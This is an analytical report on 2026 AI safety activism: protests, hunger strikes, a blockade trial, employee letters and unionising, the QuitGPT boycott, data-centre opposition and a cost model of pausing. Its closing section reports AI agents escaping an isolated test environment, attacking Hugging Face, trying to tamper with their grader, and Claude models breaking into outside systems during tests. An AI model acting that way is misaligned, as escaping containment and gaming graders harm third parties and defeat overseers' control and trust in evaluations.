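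The sit-in study is more relevant, but Biggs and Andrews explained that its targets were vulnerable because they were businesses rather than governments, stood in the middle of town where everyone could see the disruption, and already depended on Black customers. Protest also spread quickly from city to city. Biggs and Andrews expected disruption to achieve less against a target that is out of sight or does not depend on the protesters as customers. A picket outside the office of a company that sells software over the internet keeps hardly any customers away.

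They also describe research on American firms, which is more relevant to AI developers. Protests have lowered companies' share prices for a few weeks, which shows that protests can do financial harm, but not that the harm is enough to change a policy. The retailer Walmart was less likely to open a planned store if protesters had already blocked one nearby, and more likely to go ahead in isolated places, where a protest had little chance of spreading. A company that needs many sites may therefore worry about a local defeat more than the loss of one site would justify.

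Wasow's results apply only to campaigns that hope to influence voters and legislators. They give such campaigns a strong reason to avoid violence. They give less reason to expect gains from marching, because the parties were already divided over civil rights in the 1960s, and voters who cared about the issue knew which way to vote.

The average effect across many cities is the hardest finding to apply to AI developers. If a sit-in raises a city's chance of desegregating from 10 to 36 per cent, a movement active in 66 cities can expect to win a fair number of them. A movement facing five companies may win none, and it can't treat them as five separate attempts, because each company watches the others. Shopkeepers watched each other too. In Austin, the managers of two national chains refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, and in Nashville six stores desegregated their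 counters at the same time so that none would stand out. Like Birmingham's merchants, these shopkeepers could act together because their main competitors were on the same few streets, whereas an AI company's competitors may be in another country.

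## Marches, hunger strikes and blockades at AI companies

Since 2024, protesters from several groups have marched, fasted and blocked doors at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stop the AI Race, a group founded by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, has one demand. It wants the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause development of the most capable ("frontier") models if every other major company in the world "credibly does the same" (quoted in Financial Express, 2026). The pause is conditional because a company that stops alone may only lose its lead to a competitor.

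### The groups and their demands

A company gives up less by promising a conditional pause than by pausing. If four of five major developers make the promise and the fifth refuses, nobody has to stop, and the four lose no ground to the fifth. A chief executive who says he would like to slow down but can't do so alone therefore has little reason to refuse to make the promise. He would still take some risk, because he would be admitting to investors and regulators that his next product may be too dangerous to build.

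According to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, the organisers would leave existing systems in use and stop only the training of larger, more capable ones. Researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety. The weakness of the demand is that any one developer can prevent the pause. Someone would also have to check that rivals had really stopped, but the demand does not specify who.

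PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, wants a pause in frontier development. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), it does not allow civil disobedience. Stop AI, a small group from the East Bay, near San Francisco, blocks doors and wants a permanent international ban, because its members think AI will probably lead to human extinction. In Britain, Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*

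The newest of these groups, Irreplaceable, began work in August 2026. Its founders are climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national trade unions, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The group wants a freeze until ordinary people have more say in how AI is used, a share of the wealth it creates and better safeguards against its dangers, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*.

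A chief executive could immediately make the promise Trazzi asked for, but no company could set up a binding citizens' assembly or share out the whole industry's profits. Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable therefore need governments to act even if every company gives in.

### How many people came

In late February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug claimed 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had attracted a few dozen people. In March, Trazzi counted "nearly 200" people on a march in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

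Attendance counts for the next San Francisco march, on 11 July, differ by a factor of nearly two. The San Francisco Chronicle, as relayed by Hindustan Times, reported over 200 people, rf-news' *San Francisco* about 350, and Financial Express about 400. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reported only "hundreds". People join and leave during a march, so reporters who counted at different times may all have been right.

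Stop the AI Race drew smaller crowds in San Francisco after July but spread to new places. On 17 September, dozens of people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and City Hall, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. Anthropic's office was next to a technology conference that had brought about 43,000 people to the city. On 14 November, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI and about 100 in Paris, as AFP reported in Metro Libre's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. Stop the AI Race had organised gatherings in some 20 cities that day.

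Irreplaceable's walkouts on 20 October were spread even more thinly. KQED counted 50 cities and campuses across the country, but Fox 5 DC's *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze* gave the organisers' forecast that students from more than 50 campuses alone would take part. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company raised about $81 billion that week. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, reported more than 100 demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters and saw police arrest at least four for blocking the front doors. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO* cites the Guardian's counts of about three dozen protesters at the headquarters by 11 a.m. and about 30 outside the Nasdaq exchange in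 New York.

### What the protests withheld

For Niebuhr and Case, an act is coercive if it deprives an opponent of something he needs. The San Francisco marches of July and November took place on Saturdays, when most office workers are at home, so they deprived the companies of little. Marching on a weekday would have made little difference, because people can use ChatGPT without visiting OpenAI's office.

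Blockades and occupations come closer to coercion. Members of Stop AI repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors between October 2024 and February 2025. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. They stayed for two hours before police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, an anti-AI group, organised the protest as part of a campaign to make politicians "Dump Big Tech".

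| Action | What it kept from an AI company | How it could still have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marches in London and San Francisco | Nothing | By changing the minds of onlookers, staff or officials |
| Hunger strikes | Nothing | Through pity, or fear of how a death would look |
| Campus walkouts, October 2026 | Nothing, since the students missed their universities' classes | By winning over legislators |
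| Washington lobby occupation, August 2026 | The normal use of a lobby for two hours | Through publicity |
| Blocked doors at OpenAI and Anthropic | An entrance, until police cleared it | Through publicity, and through any trial that followed |
| Call for OpenAI and Anthropic staff to leave, September 2026 | Nothing unless people resigned | By persuading people whose work the companies need |

Blocking a door is also harder to justify than a boycott, because it keeps other people out, whereas a boycotter only withholds his own money. A month-long blockade might have hurt OpenAI, though its staff could have worked elsewhere. Stop AI itself mainly credited its blockades with winning publicity. In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, a spokesperson for the group says they "have gotten attention around the world".

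Nearly all these actions were therefore appeals to conscience or public opinion. Such appeals can matter a great deal, as they did at Selma, where the marchers withheld nothing from Congress either. But the police at Selma beat people in front of cameras. rf-news reports that police closed streets for the July march in San Francisco and that nobody clashed with them. This was better for the marchers, but it gave the rest of the country less reason to watch. The companies were under little pressure to respond, and Financial Express wrote after the march that they had not directly answered the group's demand.

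A campaign against AI in schools shows how a more dependent target may respond. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes how parents and students rallied in November outside Google's New York offices and in six other cities. Just over a week earlier, Google had said that it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators turned them on. Two of its customers were restricting generative AI. New York City was stopping many younger pupils from using it for a year, and Los Angeles had also limited its use. The rallies came after Google's decision, so they can't have caused it, but Google had reason to care what the schools wanted. The concession also had a drawback, because the tools Google turned off included Google Search.

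### What a hunger strike does

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded, according to UnHerd. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could destroy humanity and call for an end to its development. He ended his strike after 30 days because his "body was beginning to shut down", he told Gazetteer SF (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

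Some of the hunger striker's three requests would have been much easier for Amodei to grant than others. A meeting would have taken an hour, and Amodei already warned the public about the dangers of AI. But calling for an end to AI development would have meant giving up his company's business. Amodei may also have feared that meeting one hunger striker would attract others.

Reichstadter's fast was an appeal to conscience. Anthropic could wait it out unless other people would punish the company for letting him starve, and few seemed ready to. A Viceroy of India had to consider what millions of people might do if Gandhi died in his custody, whereas Gazetteer SF describes Stop AI as struggling to gain traction in San Francisco.

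Anthropic's employees were probably the people his fast was most likely to move, since they could see him on their way to work, and the company needs their labour. If some of them had refused to work until Amodei met him, his fast would have led to coercion, though he would have withheld nothing himself.

Another hunger strike began outside Anthropic in late November 2026. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that Elliot Callender, 22, was there on 2 December, his tenth day. It also notes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. Advocates can believe their own warnings and still be reluctant to take such measures, because someone who expects a catastrophe has no reason to starve unless he thinks it would help prevent one.

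### The blockade trial

On Saturday, 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down in front of it. The company called the police, who told the protesters they could continue on the pavement a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. This account comes from the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* (2026).

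Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner, and Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher. Kaufmyn, the first to stand trial, relied on the defence of necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her.

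The jury convicted the Stop AI protester on all four counts. The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of "first amendment issues", according to her lawyer in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could do 128 hours of community service instead of paying her fines. She went to jail on 14 August 2026, and supporters described her as the first person jailed for protesting against AI.

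A juror could have shared Kaufmyn's fears and still convicted her. The necessity defense covers a hiker who breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard, because breaking in gets him out of the cold. Chaining a door for part of a Saturday could make AI safer only by attracting attention, which the protesters could also have sought from the pavement.

NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, as saying that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". The comparison is fair in that both women accepted arrest, but Parks broke the rule she was protesting against, while Kaufmyn was not protesting against trespass law. Rawls would not have held this against her, since he thought that civil disobedients may break one law to protest against something else. However, it meant that the courts could not give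 her what she wanted by ruling in her favour. Parks's neighbours won a federal case that forced the buses to desegregate, whereas OpenAI would have gone on training models even if the jury had acquitted Kaufmyn.

District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". She had a point about the chain, which could have trapped people in a fire.

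### Who is disinherited

Niebuhr used "the disinherited" to mean people denied a fair share of power and goods, such as industrial workers and Black Americans. The marchers in July included students, AI professionals and long-time San Francisco residents. One of them, Aleesa Carbo, was on a research fellowship whose members often go on to work for companies such as Anthropic. Many of the marchers, unlike a Black customer at a Southern lunch counter, could hope for a job in the offices they were marching past.

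But the marchers say they speak for everyone, because an AI system that escaped human control could kill rich and poor alike. The public could be called powerless here because a few unelected executives decide how much of this risk everyone else runs. Krueger said the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". Trazzi added that even industry leaders had asked the US government for regulation and been rebuffed.

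Executives can have a selfish reason to accept a risk that they share, because they may gain much more from success than other people would. If success would make the head of a company one of the richest people in history but only slightly improve a nurse's life, he may accept a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe when she would refuse one in a thousand. Niebuhr would have expected him to believe sincerely that he was taking the risk for her benefit.

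King's best argument for pressure was that Alabama had kept Black people from voting. Most Americans who want a freeze on AI can't make that argument, because they can vote. If most voters want a freeze, they can elect people who will pass it. Many voters also use AI systems by choice. Part of the dispute is about facts, since someone who thinks AI will cure diseases and won't kill anybody can say that a pause would harm the sick, who also have little power.

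Americans therefore seem to lack organisation more than rights. They can still argue, as Aitchison does, that equal votes have not given them equal power. The students in Washington made that complaint with signs reading "OpenAI bought my Senator". The argument from exclusion is stronger for people outside the United States, because the marchers in Paris would also bear the risk but can't vote for the Congress that could regulate OpenAI. It is strongest for children, who can't vote anywhere.

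Some narrower complaints fit Niebuhr's idea better, because some people gain and identifiable others lose. WTXL reported that students at Florida A&M, a historically Black university, walked out on 20 October over AI surveillance and software that rejects job applicants. In London, illustrators complained that AI companies copy their work and replace them. Trazzi's conditional pause would do little for either group, because existing systems would keep screening applicants and producing pictures. Members of a coalition can march together without agreeing on what they would accept, and a company could exploit that difference by paying illustrators a licence fee and carrying on with its next model.

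### Threats and nonviolent discipline

On 21 November 2025, callers told San Francisco police that Sam Kirchner, one of the three defendants in the blockade case, had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", as Techdirt recounts. The threat remains an allegation that no court has tested. Stop AI had invited reporters to hear him speak outside the courthouse that morning. He missed his hearing, a judge issued a warrant for his arrest, and OpenAI locked down its offices, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. He then disappeared. When Gazetteer SF later asked about him, Kaufmyn turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch, saying the group was worried about him and that they could all "learn from our past mistakes".

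An alleged threat by one man can damage every group that shares his cause, including those that never use blockades. PauseAI's ban on civil disobedience protects it to some extent, because outsiders can clearly distinguish it from Stop AI. The studies of radical flanks suggest that Stop AI's blockades might even make PauseAI look more reasonable, but they don't suggest that murder would have the same effect.

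The groups have been less careful about what they say. Niebuhr admired Gandhi for not insulting individual Englishmen. In July, Trazzi led the crowd in swearing at Altman and Amodei. Kaufmyn's message to the heads of AI companies was to "regain your humanity", which at least implies that they can. But she told Democracy Now! from jail that the people behind AI care only about being "uploaded and made immortal". Employees are among the few people who could withhold something the company needs, but one who knows and likes his chief executive will probably stop listening at that point.

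### Public opinion and the turn to governments

UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* reports, citing France 24, that a study found 71 per cent of Americans expect AI to cause job losses. This measures worry about AI, not approval of the protests, and people who fear for their jobs may still resent a march that disrupts their commute. Research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people view AI as a threat. In London, however, marchers talked more readily about data centres and water, and those Transformer's reporter asked had not followed that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

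Protesters have increasingly targeted politicians, who should be more responsive to public opinion than companies are. In September they asked San Francisco's mayor to declare a local state of emergency over AI. In October demonstrators went to the Massachusetts State House, and others in Denver gathered outside the state's Public Utilities Commission to demand a moratorium, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. Stop AI began demonstrating at San Francisco's City Hall even before Kaufmyn's sentence kept her away from OpenAI.

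By November, Stop the AI Race was asking Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human mental abilities. Zack Davis, a former software engineer who was at the San Francisco march, explained in enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. A treaty would work better than a promise from chief executives, because governments could punish a company that cheated. But 150 marchers have much less influence over two presidents than over a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, who needs local votes but has no power over what a laboratory in China builds.

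## Withholding work, custom and building permits from AI companies

The marches and hunger strikes outside AI companies deprived them of almost nothing. Researchers could deprive them of more by stopping work, customers by no longer paying, and towns by refusing permits for data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. In 2026 customers and towns did some of this, while researchers mostly signed letters, argued with their managers or resigned.

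### A petition that the employers signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several smaller companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that systems could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control them. They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on technology and rules for controlling the speed of progress. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi stresses that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

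*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Zvi quotes an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The estimate is rough because it relies on LinkedIn headcounts.

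The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So the staff were joining their employers in an appeal to a government rather than putting pressure on the companies.

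Suppose a mill owner signs his workers' petition asking Parliament to shorten the working day in every mill. He may well be sincere, and he has little to lose if his rivals must shorten their hours too. But we can't tell from his signature what the workers could make him do if Parliament refused, which they would find out by walking out at five o'clock.

Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter understated the danger with phrases such as "may need". Zvi replied that the letter needed mild wording to get so many signatures. He is probably right, but the mild wording makes the signatures weak evidence of how many people would take a risk for the cause, since someone can agree that the world "may need the option" to slow down and still never refuse to work.

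People may organise more readily over their own working conditions. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. That is more signatures than "Pacing the Frontier" collected from all companies combined, though Meta is a large employer.

### Resignations

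In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned, warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans (Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026)). In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Others had left with similar warnings, but this time important colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026)). One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

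*'Gambling with our lives'* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that employees at several companies then urged their executives to pause. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman agreed. The timing suggests that the staff had some influence. But both companies had endorsed the July letter, and OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, that month, so the executives had other reasons for their statements.

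A resignation withholds one person's work. On 17 September, protesters in San Francisco called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for international limits, Africanews reported. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, gave more cautious advice when she announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which helps employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She told people thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

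The two pieces of advice conflict because a threat to leave is most effective before anyone carries it out. If ten safety researchers quit one at a time over a year, the company can replace each of them with someone who objects less. If the same ten announce that they will all leave on Friday unless the company finishes testing a model, it has to choose between finishing the tests and losing all ten at once.

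Resigning can still put pressure on a company through publicity. Biddle (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* how Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. She also published her employment agreement, which barred staff for life from criticising DeepMind. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is now looking to amend that clause. It could do so with little sacrifice, and it kept the military contracts.

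### Looking for a refusal to work

Staff at DeepMind's London office came closest to an organised refusal. In the spring Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Staff who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition for that union and another, Unite. They wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and they wanted a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they were also considering "research strikes", in which they would not do work likely to improve Gemini significantly.

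A research strike would be coercion in Case's sense. It would also slow the development of a frontier model, as Stop the AI Race wants, although DeepMind's staff had a different purpose. In the autumn, a strike was still only an idea. Google first replied with talk of "constructive dialogue", and months of meetings achieved little. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The employees told Steinhorn that, in management's view, a union may bargain over pay, hours and holidays but not over which contracts people work on. Liguori said that the companies "cannot afford strikes" but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

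About 14,000 security guards at the offices of AI and other technology companies authorised a strike on 2 September. They worked for outside contractors and complained of unfair labour practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). As of early December, no group of researchers at a leading AI company appears to have stopped work over safety.

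Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that employees of AI companies could easily form a union. In the United States, two employees who act together over working conditions have legal protection even without a recognised union. If they strike over something else, such as the danger to the public, the company can legally fire them. The essay treats this as a minor problem, because good AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable and no company wants to fire dozens at once. OpenAI was nevertheless willing to fire three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an accusation that Astral Codex Ten thinks was probably false.

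The same essay's more original proposal is that researchers at rival companies agree to refuse the same work. Executives who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, but unions face less scrutiny when they negotiate. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse to build it too. If both groups refuse, neither company falls behind the other. The essay concedes that such a deal may be on the edge of legality and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model. But the deal would let staff start a conditional pause that their employers are afraid to start.

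### The donation that Greg Brockman cancelled

OpenAI's staff have persuaded a senior executive to back down at least once. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes restrictive AI regulation. Employees objected in internal messages, which Lovely made public in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). They warned that the donation was harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026). Brockman then dropped the second half of the pledge.

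Case's distinction between a prediction and a threat is hard to apply to this warning. An employee who says that colleagues may leave is making a prediction, but she is also one of the people who could make it come true. Brockman would have reason to listen whichever she meant because, as Curi (2026) explains in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, the best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The podcaster Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, similarly argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and go elsewhere.

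The concession required little sacrifice, though, since it saved Brockman $25 million and OpenAI lost no sales. He had already given the group the first $25 million, and in October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Employees also told Curi that they had helped turn OpenAI towards supporting AI laws in Illinois and California. The company attributed its change of position to what it was seeing in its own technology, and public hostility to AI was also growing, so we can't tell how much the staff contributed.

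Google's history suggests that protesters have to defend such victories. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google withdrew from it and in 2018 promised not to build AI for weapons. According to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, Google removed the promise from its website in February 2025. Like Birmingham's merchants, who put their signs back up much sooner, it waited until the pressure was off.

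### The QuitGPT boycott

The QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel their subscriptions to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It began as a political protest against OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump (The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*), and against US immigration authorities' use of a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. By February 2026 the organisers claimed 17,000 pledges, a number that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* calls difficult to verify.

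The boycott grew at the end of that month, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network and Anthropic refused a similar deal. The organisers soon claimed more than 2.5 million participants. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that this total includes people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had quit, they would have been about 0.3 per cent of the 900 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

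Some independent evidence suggests that people left. The research firm Sensor Tower found that Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before (Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). ChatGPT downloads fell by 13 per cent that day and another 5 per cent the next, while downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 51 per cent on the 28th, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). These figures cover only one weekend, and the daily totals behind them are unpublished. They don't measure subscriptions, because deleting an app does not cancel one. The Algorithmic Bridge wrote at the time, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, that ChatGPT was losing subscribers, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have counted how many left because of the boycott.

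OpenAI has since claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, so any loss was small or brief compared with its growth. It also kept its Pentagon deal. The boycotters may have helped Anthropic more than they hurt OpenAI. That could please people who opposed the Pentagon deal, but it gives less satisfaction to those who want every company to slow down, because Anthropic also trains frontier models and can spend the extra subscription revenue on the next one.

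### Data centres that towns refuse

Opponents of data centres have a better record. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) puts the figure for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in those three months. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine's failed by one vote in the state House.

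The $130 billion is the value of the projects, not what the companies lost. A project that opponents delay by three months counts the same as one they stop for good, and a company whose plans fail in one county may build in the next. Many data centres also do ordinary computing unrelated to frontier models. Some obstacles have causes other than protest, as when Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026.

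Residents nevertheless have power that the marchers in San Francisco lack, because a developer needs a permit from councillors who depend on local votes. Case would call a council's refusal public coercion. The objection that protesters are overriding a vote hardly applies here, because elected officials made the decision.

But most residents are not asking for a pause in AI development. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, complained that electricity customers, not the developer, pay for grid improvements. A company could satisfy her by paying for the improvements itself. Others worry about water, and a company could answer them with a different cooling system. The more reasonable these demands are, the more easily a rich company can meet them and go on building. Residents can therefore make AI development slower and more expensive without wanting to stop it, and a campaign for a pause can't count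 on their support once a company makes them a good offer.

### How many people would have to leave

In Luders's terms, a company should agree to a pause when protesters can cost it more than the pause would. The estimate below shows what that would take for an invented AI company. The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users is OpenAI's, and the other figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

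1. The company sells $40 billion of services a year, and its sales are not growing. Of this, $12 billion comes from 50 million subscribers who pay $240 each, and the rest comes from businesses. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing.
2. It earns the same profit on each dollar of sales, whoever the customer is, so we can compare losses by comparing sales.
3. For six months it trains no stronger model, but it keeps selling the models it has and saves no money.
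4. If it pauses alone, rivals overtake it and it loses 20 per cent of a year's sales, or $8 billion. If every rival pauses too, it loses only 2 per cent, or $0.8 billion.
5. Boycotters stay away for a year, and no businesses join them.
6. The next model depends on 200 key researchers. Each takes a year to replace, and losing a tenth of them slows that year's work by a tenth. A month's delay costs as much as a month of pausing alone.

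| | Company pauses alone | All rivals pause too |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost through the pause | $8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Subscribers who must leave to match it | 33 million (67% of subscribers, 2.8% of weekly users) | 3.3 million (6.7% of subscribers, 0.3% of weekly users) |
| Key researchers who must leave to match it | 100 of 200 | 10 of 200 |

A boycott would have to take away two thirds of the company's subscribers to make it pause alone. If all 2.5 million people QuitGPT claimed had been subscribers and had stayed away for a year, the company would have lost $600 million. That is less than a tenth of what pausing alone would cost it, but three quarters of what pausing together with its rivals would cost. A large boycott therefore has some chance of winning a conditional pause but very little chance of winning an unconditional one. Losing free users hurts the company much less,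 because it loses some advertising revenue and perhaps some of its investors' confidence but saves the cost of answering those users' questions.

The researchers' position is much stronger. If ten of them quit, they could hurt a company as much as a shared pause would. If each departure also held up colleagues and so did twice the damage, five would be enough. Astral Codex Ten imagines a dozen top researchers threatening to walk out, which is about the right number on these assumptions.

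The result depends a good deal on these guesses. If pausing alone cost the company 40 per cent of its sales instead of 20, it would do better to carry on even if it lost every subscriber. If it could replace a researcher in three months, four times as many would have to leave. The company also has to believe the threat. Researchers who own shares in it would lose money by delaying its next model, though the best paid could live without a salary for longer than any striker Case had in mind. Researchers who leave for a rival hurt their old employer without slowing AI development.

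### If AI does the research

The staff's leverage depends on how hard they are to replace, and the companies are trying to build AI that can do their work. Suppose AI did enough of it that each departure slowed the company only half as much as before. All 200 researchers would then have to leave to hurt the company as much as pausing alone would, and 20 to hurt it as much as a shared pause would. If AI could do the whole job, no number of departures would be enough. Astral Codex Ten warns that researchers could start to become obsolete as soon as 2027 and advises them to act soon. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn much the same.

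Automation may not weaken every researcher equally. If 20 people end up supervising many AI systems, each could have more leverage than any of the 200 researchers did, at least until the company trains someone else to supervise. Researchers who don't fear for humanity might also join those who do if they expect to lose their jobs, and American law protects strikes over job losses better than strikes over the risk of extinction.

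A company that replaces researchers with computers needs more computers, and more land and electricity for them. So the towns where it wants to build may gain power to slow it down as its staff lose theirs.

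## Why AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or delayed parts of their own work, though no strike or boycott had forced them to. This may count against King's claim that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily, depending on what the companies gave up and why.

### What the companies stopped

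In July, OpenAI tested how well its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that about 1,200 agents escaped the test's isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system grading them.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had responded by pausing some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It was also worried that its next model, Astra, might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the restrictions on Astra to 7 August.

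Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had got into three outside organisations' systems during tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident on 4 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic explained what it had paused as a result and disclosed an earlier freeze in April.

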